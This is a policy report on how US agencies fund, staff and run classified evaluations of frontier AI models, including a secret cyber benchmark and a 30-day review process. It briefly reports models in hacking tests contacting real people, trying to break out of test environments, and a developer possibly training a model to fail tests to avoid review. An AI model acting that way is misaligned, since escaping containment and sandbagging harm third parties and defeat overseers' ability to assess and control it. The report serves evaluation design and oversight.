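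The setup cost has no equivalent in IFP's model. Because some tests require the center to store a model's weights, the memo proposes a facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It would contain 128 to 512 advanced chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, 512 chips would cost about $13.5 million a year, so security probably accounts for much more of the setup cost than the chips do.

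Whether the government needs to spend that money depends on how it gets access to models. IFP's figure is the better guide if developers keep the weights and let evaluators run tests on company servers, but it is much too low if evaluators need to hold the weights themselves. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using the Energy Department's classified computers in the meantime and building in stages. That seems sensible, since no public agreement obliges a developer to hand over its weights, but planning would have to start well before such an agreement exists.

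### Other sources of money

NIST could move money to CAISI from its other laboratories without waiting for a larger appropriation. IFP puts the institute's main research account at about $1.1 billion and considers roughly 70% of it flexible. But according to slides from NIST (2026), the 2026 account included $405.3 million for projects Congress chose, which left $843.9 million for NIST's own laboratories. If the laboratories' funding fell to the House's figure of $725 million, raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of it.

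Shifting less money would be easier, but CAISSI would still depend on NIST's leaders and be unpopular with the laboratories that lost funding. The administration's budget request, for example, would give CAISSI more money but cut NIST's biotechnology research by $20.4 million, which could leave the center without some of the colleagues it needs for biological tests.

The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It would suit equipment or a new laboratory. Paying permanent staff from it would cause the same problem as the technology loan, because the salaries would continue after the money ran out.

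Other agencies could pay CAISSI for tests under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy services from another. At IFP's rates, and assuming a working year of 44 weeks, an evaluation that took four people six weeks would cost about $248,000. Paid work would show which results agencies value, but it would also let the agencies with the largest budgets choose the questions. For example, the Defense Department might pay to learn whether a model is useful in war, while nobody paid to learn whether it could help a criminal attack a small hospital.

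Donations through the foundation proposed in the EPIC Act would be best spent on fellowships and research that the center could do without. If a donation paid for the core evaluation team, a donor could weaken the team by not giving again.

Charging developers would produce more reliable income, but Congress would have to allow it. Federal law generally requires agencies to pass the fees they collect to the Treasury. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) offers a precedent within the Commerce Department. It would let the International Trade Administration keep $12 million in fees despite that law.

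Because testing is voluntary, a charge for each test would penalize the companies that cooperate, and the center would lose income whenever one of them withdrew. A compulsory levy on all large developers, whether or not they submitted models, would avoid both problems. An $84 million budget split equally among the five companies with testing agreements would come to $16.8 million each. Congress should set the levy and the center's budget separately, so that a developer could not reduce the center's funding by disputing a result.

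OpenAI has already asked policymakers to fund the center better, and AI companies have signed a letter, organized by the advocacy group ARI, calling for a larger NIST budget. The Associated Press reports that some people also hope the center's new informal reporting line to the White House will bring it more money. Its budget would then depend on the favor of officials whose decisions its findings might contradict. A regular appropriation with a guaranteed minimum, instead of the current "up to" amount, would give the center more independence than any of these alternatives, and IFP's $26 million would be a reasonable minimum to start from.

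## Preparing cleared staff and secure facilities for classified tests

Security clearances and secure rooms take time to arrange, even with a bigger budget, so an agency has to arrange them before it knows which model it will test. It also has to choose whether the developer will move a copy of the model into a government facility for a classified test or government testers will take classified information to the developer.

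### Why some tests are secret

Questions that test an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons can themselves be dangerous. A question about one step in building a weapon reveals that the step matters, and an official who told a company that its model had answered correctly would confirm part of the design.

The results of a hacking test are often more sensitive than the tasks in it. When Mythos found weaknesses in classified government systems, an attacker could have used the record of what it did as instructions. Officials can share such a record safely only after they have fixed the flaws, and fixing older systems can take years.

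Some tests also need secret information for comparison. Suppose a model can write a program that shuts down a common type of power station controller. That matters less if hostile governments already have such a program, but officials might know that they do only from a spy or an intercepted message. Publishing the comparison could expose the source.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to check, because fewer people can spot a bad question. An agency should therefore classify as little of the test as possible. To test what models know about nuclear weapons, it might write 90 unclassified questions about related physics and engineering and 10 classified questions about weapon design. If models that do well on the 90 also tend to do well on the 10, the agency can use the unclassified questions as an early warning and reserve the secure facility for models that do well on them.

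### Clearances

A clearance is official permission to see secrets up to a certain level. An applicant fills in a long form about foreign contacts, debts and drug use, investigators check it, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance. The Energy Department, which controls nuclear weapons secrets, has its own system, where a Q clearance corresponds roughly to Top Secret elsewhere.

In 2025, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret clearance cases took about eight months on average. An agency can sometimes grant an interim clearance much sooner, but that clearance gives only limited access to nuclear weapons information. A Tech Force recruit who waited eight months would have 16 months of a two-year term left for classified work.

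CAISI hires only US citizens, so most of its staff could apply for a clearance, but NIST does not list one as a condition of employment. The center needs only a few cleared people in each specialty, including someone who can run the model.

If the model is moved to a government laboratory, staff who already hold clearances can test it. But they may not know how to get the best performance from the model, and the developer's engineers cannot help during a secret test unless they are cleared too. Each developer should therefore have a few engineers cleared in advance.

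If the testers go to the developer instead, more of its employees may need clearances, including the administrators who could read the servers' memory or logs. The company also needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified material. Officials review its owners and directors for foreign influence, and this review can be slow for a developer with investors abroad.

### Secure rooms and isolated computers

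Classified work needs a room that an official has inspected and accredited for that kind of information. The most sensitive intelligence requires a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which has controlled entry, alarms, walls that resist eavesdropping and a ban on phones. Building and accrediting a new one can easily take a year, so a small center would do better to borrow one. For example, CAISI's San Francisco staff could try to use rooms at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory about 45 miles away. The agencies would normally need a written agreement to share a room, and the host's own work could take priority when it is busy.

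A room at the developer's offices would be more convenient for its engineers. But the government would need one at each company it wanted to test this way, and the rooms might stand empty between models.

The computers in the room must not connect to public networks, both to protect the secrets and to contain the model. During UK AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, models contacted real people and organizations, which they could not have done from an isolated network.

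Isolation can also lower a model's score. Staff can't download software on an isolated network, so they have to collect every program beforehand, scan it for malware and carry it in. If the model fails because a tool is missing or out of date, its score will understate its ability. Testers can reduce this problem by rehearsing the test with harmless questions on an unclassified copy of the network.

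### Moving the model or the testers

Moving a frontier model is physically easy. If its weights were 2 trillion numbers of one byte each, they would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. They would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and 40 of these chips might be enough to run the model comfortably. A cluster of 128 chips, the smallest that the Federation of American Scientists suggests, could then run three copies at once.

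Getting the model to work after the move is harder. Developers tune their software to their own data centers, and Google designs its own chips for its models. On a government cluster with different chips, such a model might run slowly or need months of engineering first. The developer would also have to hand over its private software for running the model and repeat much of the work for later versions.

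A portable drive is also easy to steal. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's facility to meet Security Level 5, the highest level in a scheme from the research organization RAND. The federation cites researchers at Gladstone AI, a consultancy, who think neither existing data centers nor the AI companies are secure enough. If the researchers are right, the weights are not safe with the developer either, but a second copy still gives thieves another target.

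The federation's plan allows six months to arrange temporary access to the Energy Department's classified computers. Construction of a permanent facility would begin 12 to 18 months after the start, and the center would reach full capacity after 18 months. This schedule looks optimistic for a building of this kind, so the temporary arrangement could last for years.

If the weights stay with the developer, the secret questions have to be sent there. Cleared testers could bring them to an isolated part of the developer's data center, or type them in a government room and send them over an encrypted line. Either way, the questions end up in the memory of the developer's machines. As a compromise, the developer could place its model in one of the separate data centers that Amazon and Microsoft run for classified work, though it would then have to trust the cloud company as well.

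The best place to run a test depends on whether the test material or the model would do more damage if it leaked. Nuclear weapon design information should stay inside government, so the company should send its model to a government facility. For a test that uses only a few moderately sensitive chemistry questions, sending two cleared testers to the company would be cheaper and would put the model at less risk.

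### Keeping and deleting data

A developer will usually want the government to delete its model after the test. The government has reasons to keep the results, including federal records law and the need to compare the model with later ones. The access agreement that the developer signs should therefore set separate terms for the weights and the results, with a deletion date for the weights and a list of the people who may read the results.

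A drive that has been used in a classified system generally can't go back to the developer, so staff have to destroy it or keep it locked up. If testers fine-tune a model on classified material, the altered weights may reveal that material and become classified too, in which case the developer can't have them back.

Deleting the weights makes it difficult to repeat a disputed test. The government could address this by recording a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The developer would keep the original files, and testers who needed the model again could check those files against the fingerprint.

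When the test takes place at the company, the government's questions must be deleted instead. The developer has to switch off its ordinary logging and backups on the machines used for the test, and someone with a clearance has to confirm that it did.

### The nuclear partnership with Anthropic

The NNSA already had the cleared experts and secure facilities to test AI for nuclear risks, but it had no frontier model. Its partnership with Anthropic began in April 2024, and the two announced their classifier for nuclear conversations on August 21, 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). Sixteen months is far too long for a review before release, but the list of warning signs from the tests can be useful for many models.

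The NNSA supplied example prompts as well as the list. Anthropic used the examples to generate more prompts, ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled each prompt correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier was 96.2% accurate on the artificial prompts. It detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons query. These misses made up 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been weapons queries (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

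FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been weapons queries, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 would have been harmless. That is too few harmless prompts to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81.

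False alarms matter more in real use because hardly anyone is trying to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 10 are real attempts to get dangerous help. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 9 or 10 attempts the classifier caught.

Anthropic deals with this by adding a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, the tool recognized that conversations about Middle East news were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were trying dangerous prompts without knowing that it was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, though Anthropic did not say how many attempts the testers made. At the time of the announcement, the classifier covered only part of Claude's traffic.

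These figures measure how well a program sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. The NNSA has not published its findings on the latter.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

OpenAI is the clearest public example of a developer moving its model to the government. In January 2025, it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, were to share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. OpenAI also agreed to have researchers with clearances advise on safety.

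The laboratories wanted the model for research rather than safety testing, but installing it meant solving many of the same problems, including how to bring in the weights, run them on a government machine and get the developer's staff the right clearances. Scientists could run a classified test of the model's nuclear capabilities on that machine with much less preparation than CAISI would need elsewhere. The main weakness is that an installed copy soon becomes outdated, so the laboratory would need a standing arrangement to receive each new version before its release.

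### The TRAINS Taskforce

The center now called CAISI formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to combine expertise that no single agency has. According to NIST, the original members came from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Ten national laboratories joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

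CAISSI chairs the taskforce and, in slides from NIST (2026), calls itself the government's central hub for model testing. MeriTalk reported that the members' job is to develop new tests, assess national security risks together and simulate attacks on models, using their own experts and equipment. In a biological test, for example, CAISSI could deal with the developer and run the model while a cleared scientist from another agency judged the answers.

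The government has not published a list of the taskforce's classified tests or said how many are complete. According to NIST (2026), the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, but this shows only that such tests are possible. The taskforce's growing membership is weak evidence of activity, since an agency can join without assigning anyone full time.

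The NSA may be doing much more on its own. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name his sources or the models. He also calls the NSA the only federal agency able to test top models, overlooking CAISI's evaluations and the NNSA's nuclear work, though his claim is more plausible for advanced code-breaking.

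### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice, so a model that finds a shortcut can weaken it without breaking into any computer. VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it.

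The public learned about this in a confusing order. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. On Wednesday, the NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to move to those same standards faster, because AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in older systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, naturally assumed that the NSA's warning was linked to Anthropic's paper.

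Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed a discovery, separate from Anthropic's research, that affects encryption algorithms in current use. He called it "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.

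To confirm a discovery like this, an agency needs a secure way to receive it and mathematicians who can follow the argument. The NCSC has access to both because it is part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, although it has not disclosed who checked the work or how. A civilian evaluation center without cleared cryptographers would have had to rely on someone else's judgment.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and added safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

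The NSA's advisory gave network operators something to do without revealing the weaknesses, much as the NNSA's list helped Anthropic without revealing weapon designs. But withholding the details caused confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes growing speculation that banks and much of the internet were about to become vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the danger and that Bitcoin's price plunged. The agencies could have reduced the confusion by stating on Wednesday that there were two separate discoveries, as the NCSC did a day later.

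The NSA is considering much tighter controls on this research. Companies' cryptography researchers might need clearances, and the agency might get the first look at important results, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. Restricting this research would also be legally harder than restricting nuclear weapons design, which is secret by law even when a private person works it out. The general classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, which may not include a company's own mathematical results.

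Supporters of controls can point to the damage a stolen method could do before everyone has replaced the old encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that the government should decide who sees such work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on with the research. Two American companies made their discoveries separately, which supports Soghoian's argument because others may well find the same weaknesses. Secrecy can still give defenders some time, though probably not much.

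Clearance rules would make such delays worse. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. At the 2025 pace, researchers who applied for Top Secret clearances in January 2027 would typically get them around September. The government could also classify foreign researchers' own work and bar them from reading it.

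## Designing a classified cyber benchmark and setting its threshold

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until August 1, 2026 to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set the score at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Cleared staff and secure rooms let the agencies run such a test, but the results are meaningful only if the test is well designed.

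### What section 3(a) asks for

The instructions take up one paragraph of the order, section 3(a). The Federal Register text requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", set the threshold, and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The paragraph does not list the abilities to test or specify how often to revise the threshold.

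It then leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, and readers disagree about what that means. Defense One takes it to mean deciding which models meet the threshold, which is the usual reading. It could also mean setting the threshold itself, which would let the director overrule the Treasury and CISA. Senator Budd's office (2026), in a letter about CAISI's halted publications, read it as the power to decide when to share assessments with developers.

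The order allows up to 30 days of access to covered models, but the agencies need the benchmark to find out whether a model is covered. At least one run therefore has to happen before the 30 days begin. The order does not specify how the NSA gets the model for that run or how long the run may take.

Officials have not publicly described the benchmark's tasks, scoring or cutoff. On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete, according to The Next Web, but did not mention the benchmark. On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to the leading developers and wanted access to "all the models". He did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased model.

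### Building a hacking benchmark

Any hacking benchmark involves the same few design choices. The NSA has presumably faced all of them, but how it settled them is secret.

Designers usually start from the harm they fear and identify the abilities a model would need to cause it. To black out a city, for example, a model might have to enter a utility's office network, cross into the network that runs the equipment, and send commands that the equipment will execute. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark of similar steps in June. It tests whether a model can run commands on someone else's computer, turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, and reach a restricted network.

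The NSA could also borrow from developers' own safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company has published a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The policies specify capability levels at which a model needs further tests or stronger safeguards, though the Forum admits these levels are hard to set.

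The tasks must represent a wide range of real attacks. Five simulated hospitals with the same flaw in the same software are closer to one task than to five, so designers vary the software, its age and the quality of the defenses. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that current tests measure only basic skills and that public ones were no longer useful by late 2025. He wants longer attacks on copies of real working systems. These are harder to run safely because models may try to break out of the test and into the cloud machines running it, as his company has seen.

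A score also depends on how much the testers spend on each attempt. If a model finishes 10% of the tasks at $50 an attempt and 30% at $2,000, a threshold of 25% would be meaningless without a spending limit. A limit that suits a lone criminal would be far too low for a foreign intelligence service.

Testers also have to decide whether the model works alone or in a team. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face breach worked as a team. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the important abilities increasingly come from several models acting together, which a benchmark for a single model does not capture.

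Human baselines show what a score means in practice. If a professional needs two days for a task that a computer science student cannot finish at all, a model that finishes it in an hour gives the student a new and dangerous ability. But baselines are expensive. If three professionals each spent 16 hours on each of 50 tasks, the work would take 2,400 hours and cost $360,000 at $150 an hour. For 400 tasks, it would cost nearly $2.9 million. The NSA has its own hackers, but they have other work to do, so it might collect baselines for only a sample of the tasks.

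Partial credit gives earlier warning. A model that completes four stages of a five-stage attack has not broken in, but its successor might. However, a model that completes 60% of the attacks and earns no credit on the rest would have the same average score as one that always stops after the third stage, though only the first can do any damage yet. Testers should therefore report the rate of complete success next to the partial score.

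Finally, the tasks have to stay out of training data. Testers can retire a task after using it on a few models, keep some tasks in reserve, and put a unique random string in each file to check later whether a model has memorized the string. They can also compare a model's scores on old and new tasks. A higher score on the old tasks suggests a leak, but the difference could be due to chance if the sets are small. With 50 tasks in each set, a model that succeeded on 45% of the old tasks and 30% of the new ones would still be within the margin of error, which is about 19 points for the difference.

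### How many tasks are enough

A benchmark contains only a sample of the attacks a model could attempt, so its score is an estimate. If a model tries each of n independent tasks once and succeeds on 30% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ n). With 50 tasks, the margin is about 13 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on attacks of this kind could plausibly be from 17% to 43%. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 4.5 points and the plausible range narrows to 25.5% to 34.5%.

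If the cutoff were 35%, the short test could not show whether the model was above or below it, while the long test would put the model just below it. If the cutoff were 32%, even 400 tasks would be too few to tell. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 2,000 tasks, because halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

Running the same 50 tasks ten times each shows how reliably the model solves those 50, but it reveals little about how the model would do on others, so it can't replace running 500 different tasks. A similar problem arises when tasks share a setting. Designers might save money by building 40 simulated networks and setting ten tasks on each. If a model that solves one task on a network tends to solve the others (a correlation of 0.3, say), the 400 tasks provide only as much information as about 108 independent ones, and the margin of error nearly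 doubles to 8.6 points.

These margins cover only chance variation in which tasks are included in the test. If the testers give the model poor tools, its score will be too low however many tasks they use.

### Choosing the cutoff

A cutoff can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Suppose officials consider a model dangerous if it would succeed in at least 35% of realistic attacks. The table shows how different cutoffs classify a dangerous model with a true success rate of 40% and a less capable one with a true rate of 30%.

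| Score needed to count as covered | Chance of missing the 40% model | Chance of flagging the 30% model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 tasks | 5% | 55% |
| 18 of 50 tasks | 24% | 22% |
| 21 of 50 tasks | 56% | 5% |
| 140 of 400 tasks | 2% | 2% |

Moving the cutoff on the short test only exchanges one kind of error for the other. A longer test reduces both.

Under the order, a false alarm does fairly little harm to the developer, which goes through an unnecessary review of up to 30 days in a program it chose to join. A miss allows a dangerous model to be released without review, which is a reason to set a low cutoff. But false alarms also take up testers' time, and a company whose harmless models keep getting flagged may stop volunteering.

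Testing in two stages would limit both problems. Officials could clear any model that solved fewer than 10 of the 50 tasks, cover any that solved more than 25, and give the long test to those that solved 10 to 25. The dangerous model in the table would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being cleared at the first stage, and the less capable one would have about the same chance of being covered.

Any fixed cutoff also becomes less useful as models improve. If the best model scored 20% in January and scores rose by two points a month, it would pass a 35% cutoff in September, and models three months behind would pass in December. Within a year or two, almost every new model would be covered, and the label would no longer help officials decide which ones to examine first. Some of those models would be free to download, so holding back a closed model with the same abilities for 30 days would protect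 very little.

The agencies would have good reason to raise the cutoff once defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the tasks represent. Keeping the number of reviews manageable is a weaker reason, because a model that can shut down a power station is just as dangerous when five other models can do it too.

The August framework may instead use a threshold that rises as models improve, since it reportedly covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities. That would keep the list of covered models short, but a model slightly behind the most capable one could be dangerous and still go unreviewed. It would be safer to tie the threshold to a specific harm, reassess it every six months, and decide separately which covered models to examine most closely.

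### The August framework and the lawsuit over it

The voluntary framework sets out how developers submit models for review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commented on a draft, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, during development, and the White House agreed. Companies often run such tests on ordinary users, so some people could use a model before its review.

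Sources who described the August 4 meetings to Axios said the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review. The framework reportedly states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official replied that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

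Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the program, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon sent 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

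No further release came, and on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

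The government cited three exemptions for the seven-page document. They protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. The classification exemption is odd because officials had treated the framework as unclassified in August. Perhaps part of the document is classified, or officials classified it later. The privilege exemption is also hard to reconcile with showing a finished framework to a group of companies.

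### How much should be secret

The government has good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to pass, or to fail if it wanted to avoid review. Hostile governments could use them to measure and improve their own hacking models, as Campus Technology notes. They could also work out which American systems the NSA worries about most, particularly if the tasks copied real networks.

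But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose 5 of 50 tasks are impossible because a file is missing. A model that can solve 36% of the working tasks would then solve about 16, for a score of 32%, and could fall below a 35% cutoff that it should have exceeded. Outsiders would probably notice the missing file in a public benchmark, but in a classified one, a few overworked people would have to find it.

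Forlini reports that some smaller companies attended the August 4 meetings, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely left out. A company that has not seen the framework cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, so it cannot plan a release date around a possible review. Customers also will not know what a model had to do to pass.

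Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers can decline to take part in the review but cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The label would have little legal effect on a company that declined the review, because the order attaches no penalty to the label, but the government could consider it when awarding contracts or imposing export controls.

Democratic senators and a left-right coalition have called for more openness. In an August 3 letter, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers toward Chinese ones.

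Under export controls on encryption, De Mooy notes, companies could look up the key length at which the rules applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or a model's abilities, that would tell developers when to expect a classified test.

Computing power is easy to measure and known before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the draft Great American AI Act uses 10²⁶. But a fixed threshold misses more capable models as training methods improve. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer in 2028 could match a 10²⁶-operation model from 2026 with a quarter of the computing and stay under the limit. Further training can also make a finished model much better at hacking with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore treats computing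 power as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

The agencies could publish a lot about the benchmark without helping an attacker, including the kinds of ability they test, the number of tasks, the margin of error, the spending limit and the skill level of the people in the human baseline. Whether to publish the cutoff is harder to decide, because developers could then aim just below it. A vague public description, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without help", would let most small companies rule themselves out and would reveal much less than the exact cutoff.

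### The NSA as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert can catch its errors. This slightly overstates the NSA's role, since the Treasury and CISA share the job of setting the threshold and the director has to consult several officials before determining whether a model meets it. But none of them has the NSA's knowledge of hacking, so they may find it hard to challenge the agency on whether a task is realistic.

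The NSA also has an interest in a low cutoff, because developers will then offer the government more unreleased models, and Kosiba has said his agency wants all of them. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has set the cutoff with this in mind, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

The federation wants the Defense Department to bring in FFRDCs as independent assessors. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

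These laboratories are independent of AI companies but much less independent of the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centers as dependent on federal support, though their sponsors expect objective advice. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. The laboratories would be good at finding broken tasks and bad statistics, but they would be in a weaker position to tell their sponsor that its cutoff was too low. An Energy Department laboratory such as Los Alamos, which is also an FFRDC, would have more freedom to say that to the NSA.

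The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the laboratories already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That argument is weaker for a short review. If the NSA needed ten days to test a model and an assessor took another ten to repeat the work, they would use two-thirds of a 30-day window.

An FFRDC could provide most of the benefit without that delay by checking the tasks, scoring and cutoff before any model arrived, and again whenever the agencies revised the benchmark. During a review, it would repeat the test only for models close to the cutoff, where a second result is most likely to change the decision.

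### Criteria for trusted partners

The threshold also affects who gets a model early, because the order lets developers and the government choose trusted partners for covered models. By early August about 100 organizations had early access to advanced models, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

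A place on the list is valuable because a bank with early access can repair its software before criminals get a similar model, and a security company could use a few weeks' head start to win customers from its rivals. Without published criteria, a rejected company cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked political connections in Washington.

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for access to a model, based on what an organization does. For example, a company might qualify because it maintains software that thousands of hospitals use or runs a large part of the power grid. It would also have to show that it could keep the model secure, record who used it and fix the flaws it found.

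Strict security rules would shut out many of the small organizations that the order is meant to help, such as rural hospitals and local utilities. A utility with 40 employees is unlikely to have anyone who could guard a frontier model or make good use of one. It would benefit more if its control software supplier had access to the model and sent it the fixes.

The government has a fair argument for keeping the partners' names private, because a published list would show thieves which organizations to target to reach an unreleased model. That argument does not apply to the criteria. Publishing the criteria would let an organization judge whether to apply without revealing who had been accepted.

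## Running an evaluation within 30 days

A 30-day review window that opens on a Monday contains 22 working days. The illustrative schedule below shows how a team could use them to test one model for hacking ability. The work takes 120 person-days, the same as in the earlier budget example, where four people worked for six weeks.

| Step | Working days | People | Runs alongside | In a one-week window |
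|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and scoping | 1–2 | 2 | Connecting the model | Finished before the model arrives |
| Connecting the model to the test system | 1–3 | 2 | Intake | Day 1 |
| Quick automated pass | 4–5 | 2 | Uplift study | Day 2 |
| Elicitation | 6–11 | 3 | Uplift study, transcripts, early expert tests | Day 3, with settings that suited older models |
| Expert-led tests | 9–17 | 3 | Elicitation, uplift study, transcripts | Days 3–4, on one target |
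| Uplift study | 4–17 | 2 | Automated pass, elicitation, expert tests | Dropped |
| Reading transcripts | 5–18 | 1 | All the tests | A small sample on day 4 |
| Checking with the developer | 18–19 | 2 | Report | One call on day 5 |
| Report | 18–22 | 3 | Developer check | A short memo on day 5 |

These steps would take 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks, if done one after another. Overlapping them saves seven weeks but makes the workload uneven. The team averages between five and six people but needs nine on days 9 to 11.

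More staff would not shorten the schedule much, because some steps have to wait for others. Testers can't run anything until they have connected the model, and they can't choose good settings until they have seen where it performs poorly. Extra staff would be more useful before the model arrives, when they can build tests and recruit volunteers.

### Setting up the model

During intake, testers ask the developer which version of the model they are getting, which safeguards are off, what settings it recommends and how the model did on the company's own tests. They also decide how to count runs that fail for reasons unrelated to the model. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), UK AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attack a simulated company network 12 times. An infrastructure fault cut one run short, and the model succeeded in the other 11. Its success rate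 was therefore 100% of completed runs or 92% of all runs. The difference hardly matters here, but testers who decide how to count after seeing the results can pick the figure they prefer.

Engineers then connect the model and check that the test network is isolated. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its models acted against real people in July 2026. It resumed most evaluations only around October 1, after strengthening its security, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A pause that long could last an entire review window.

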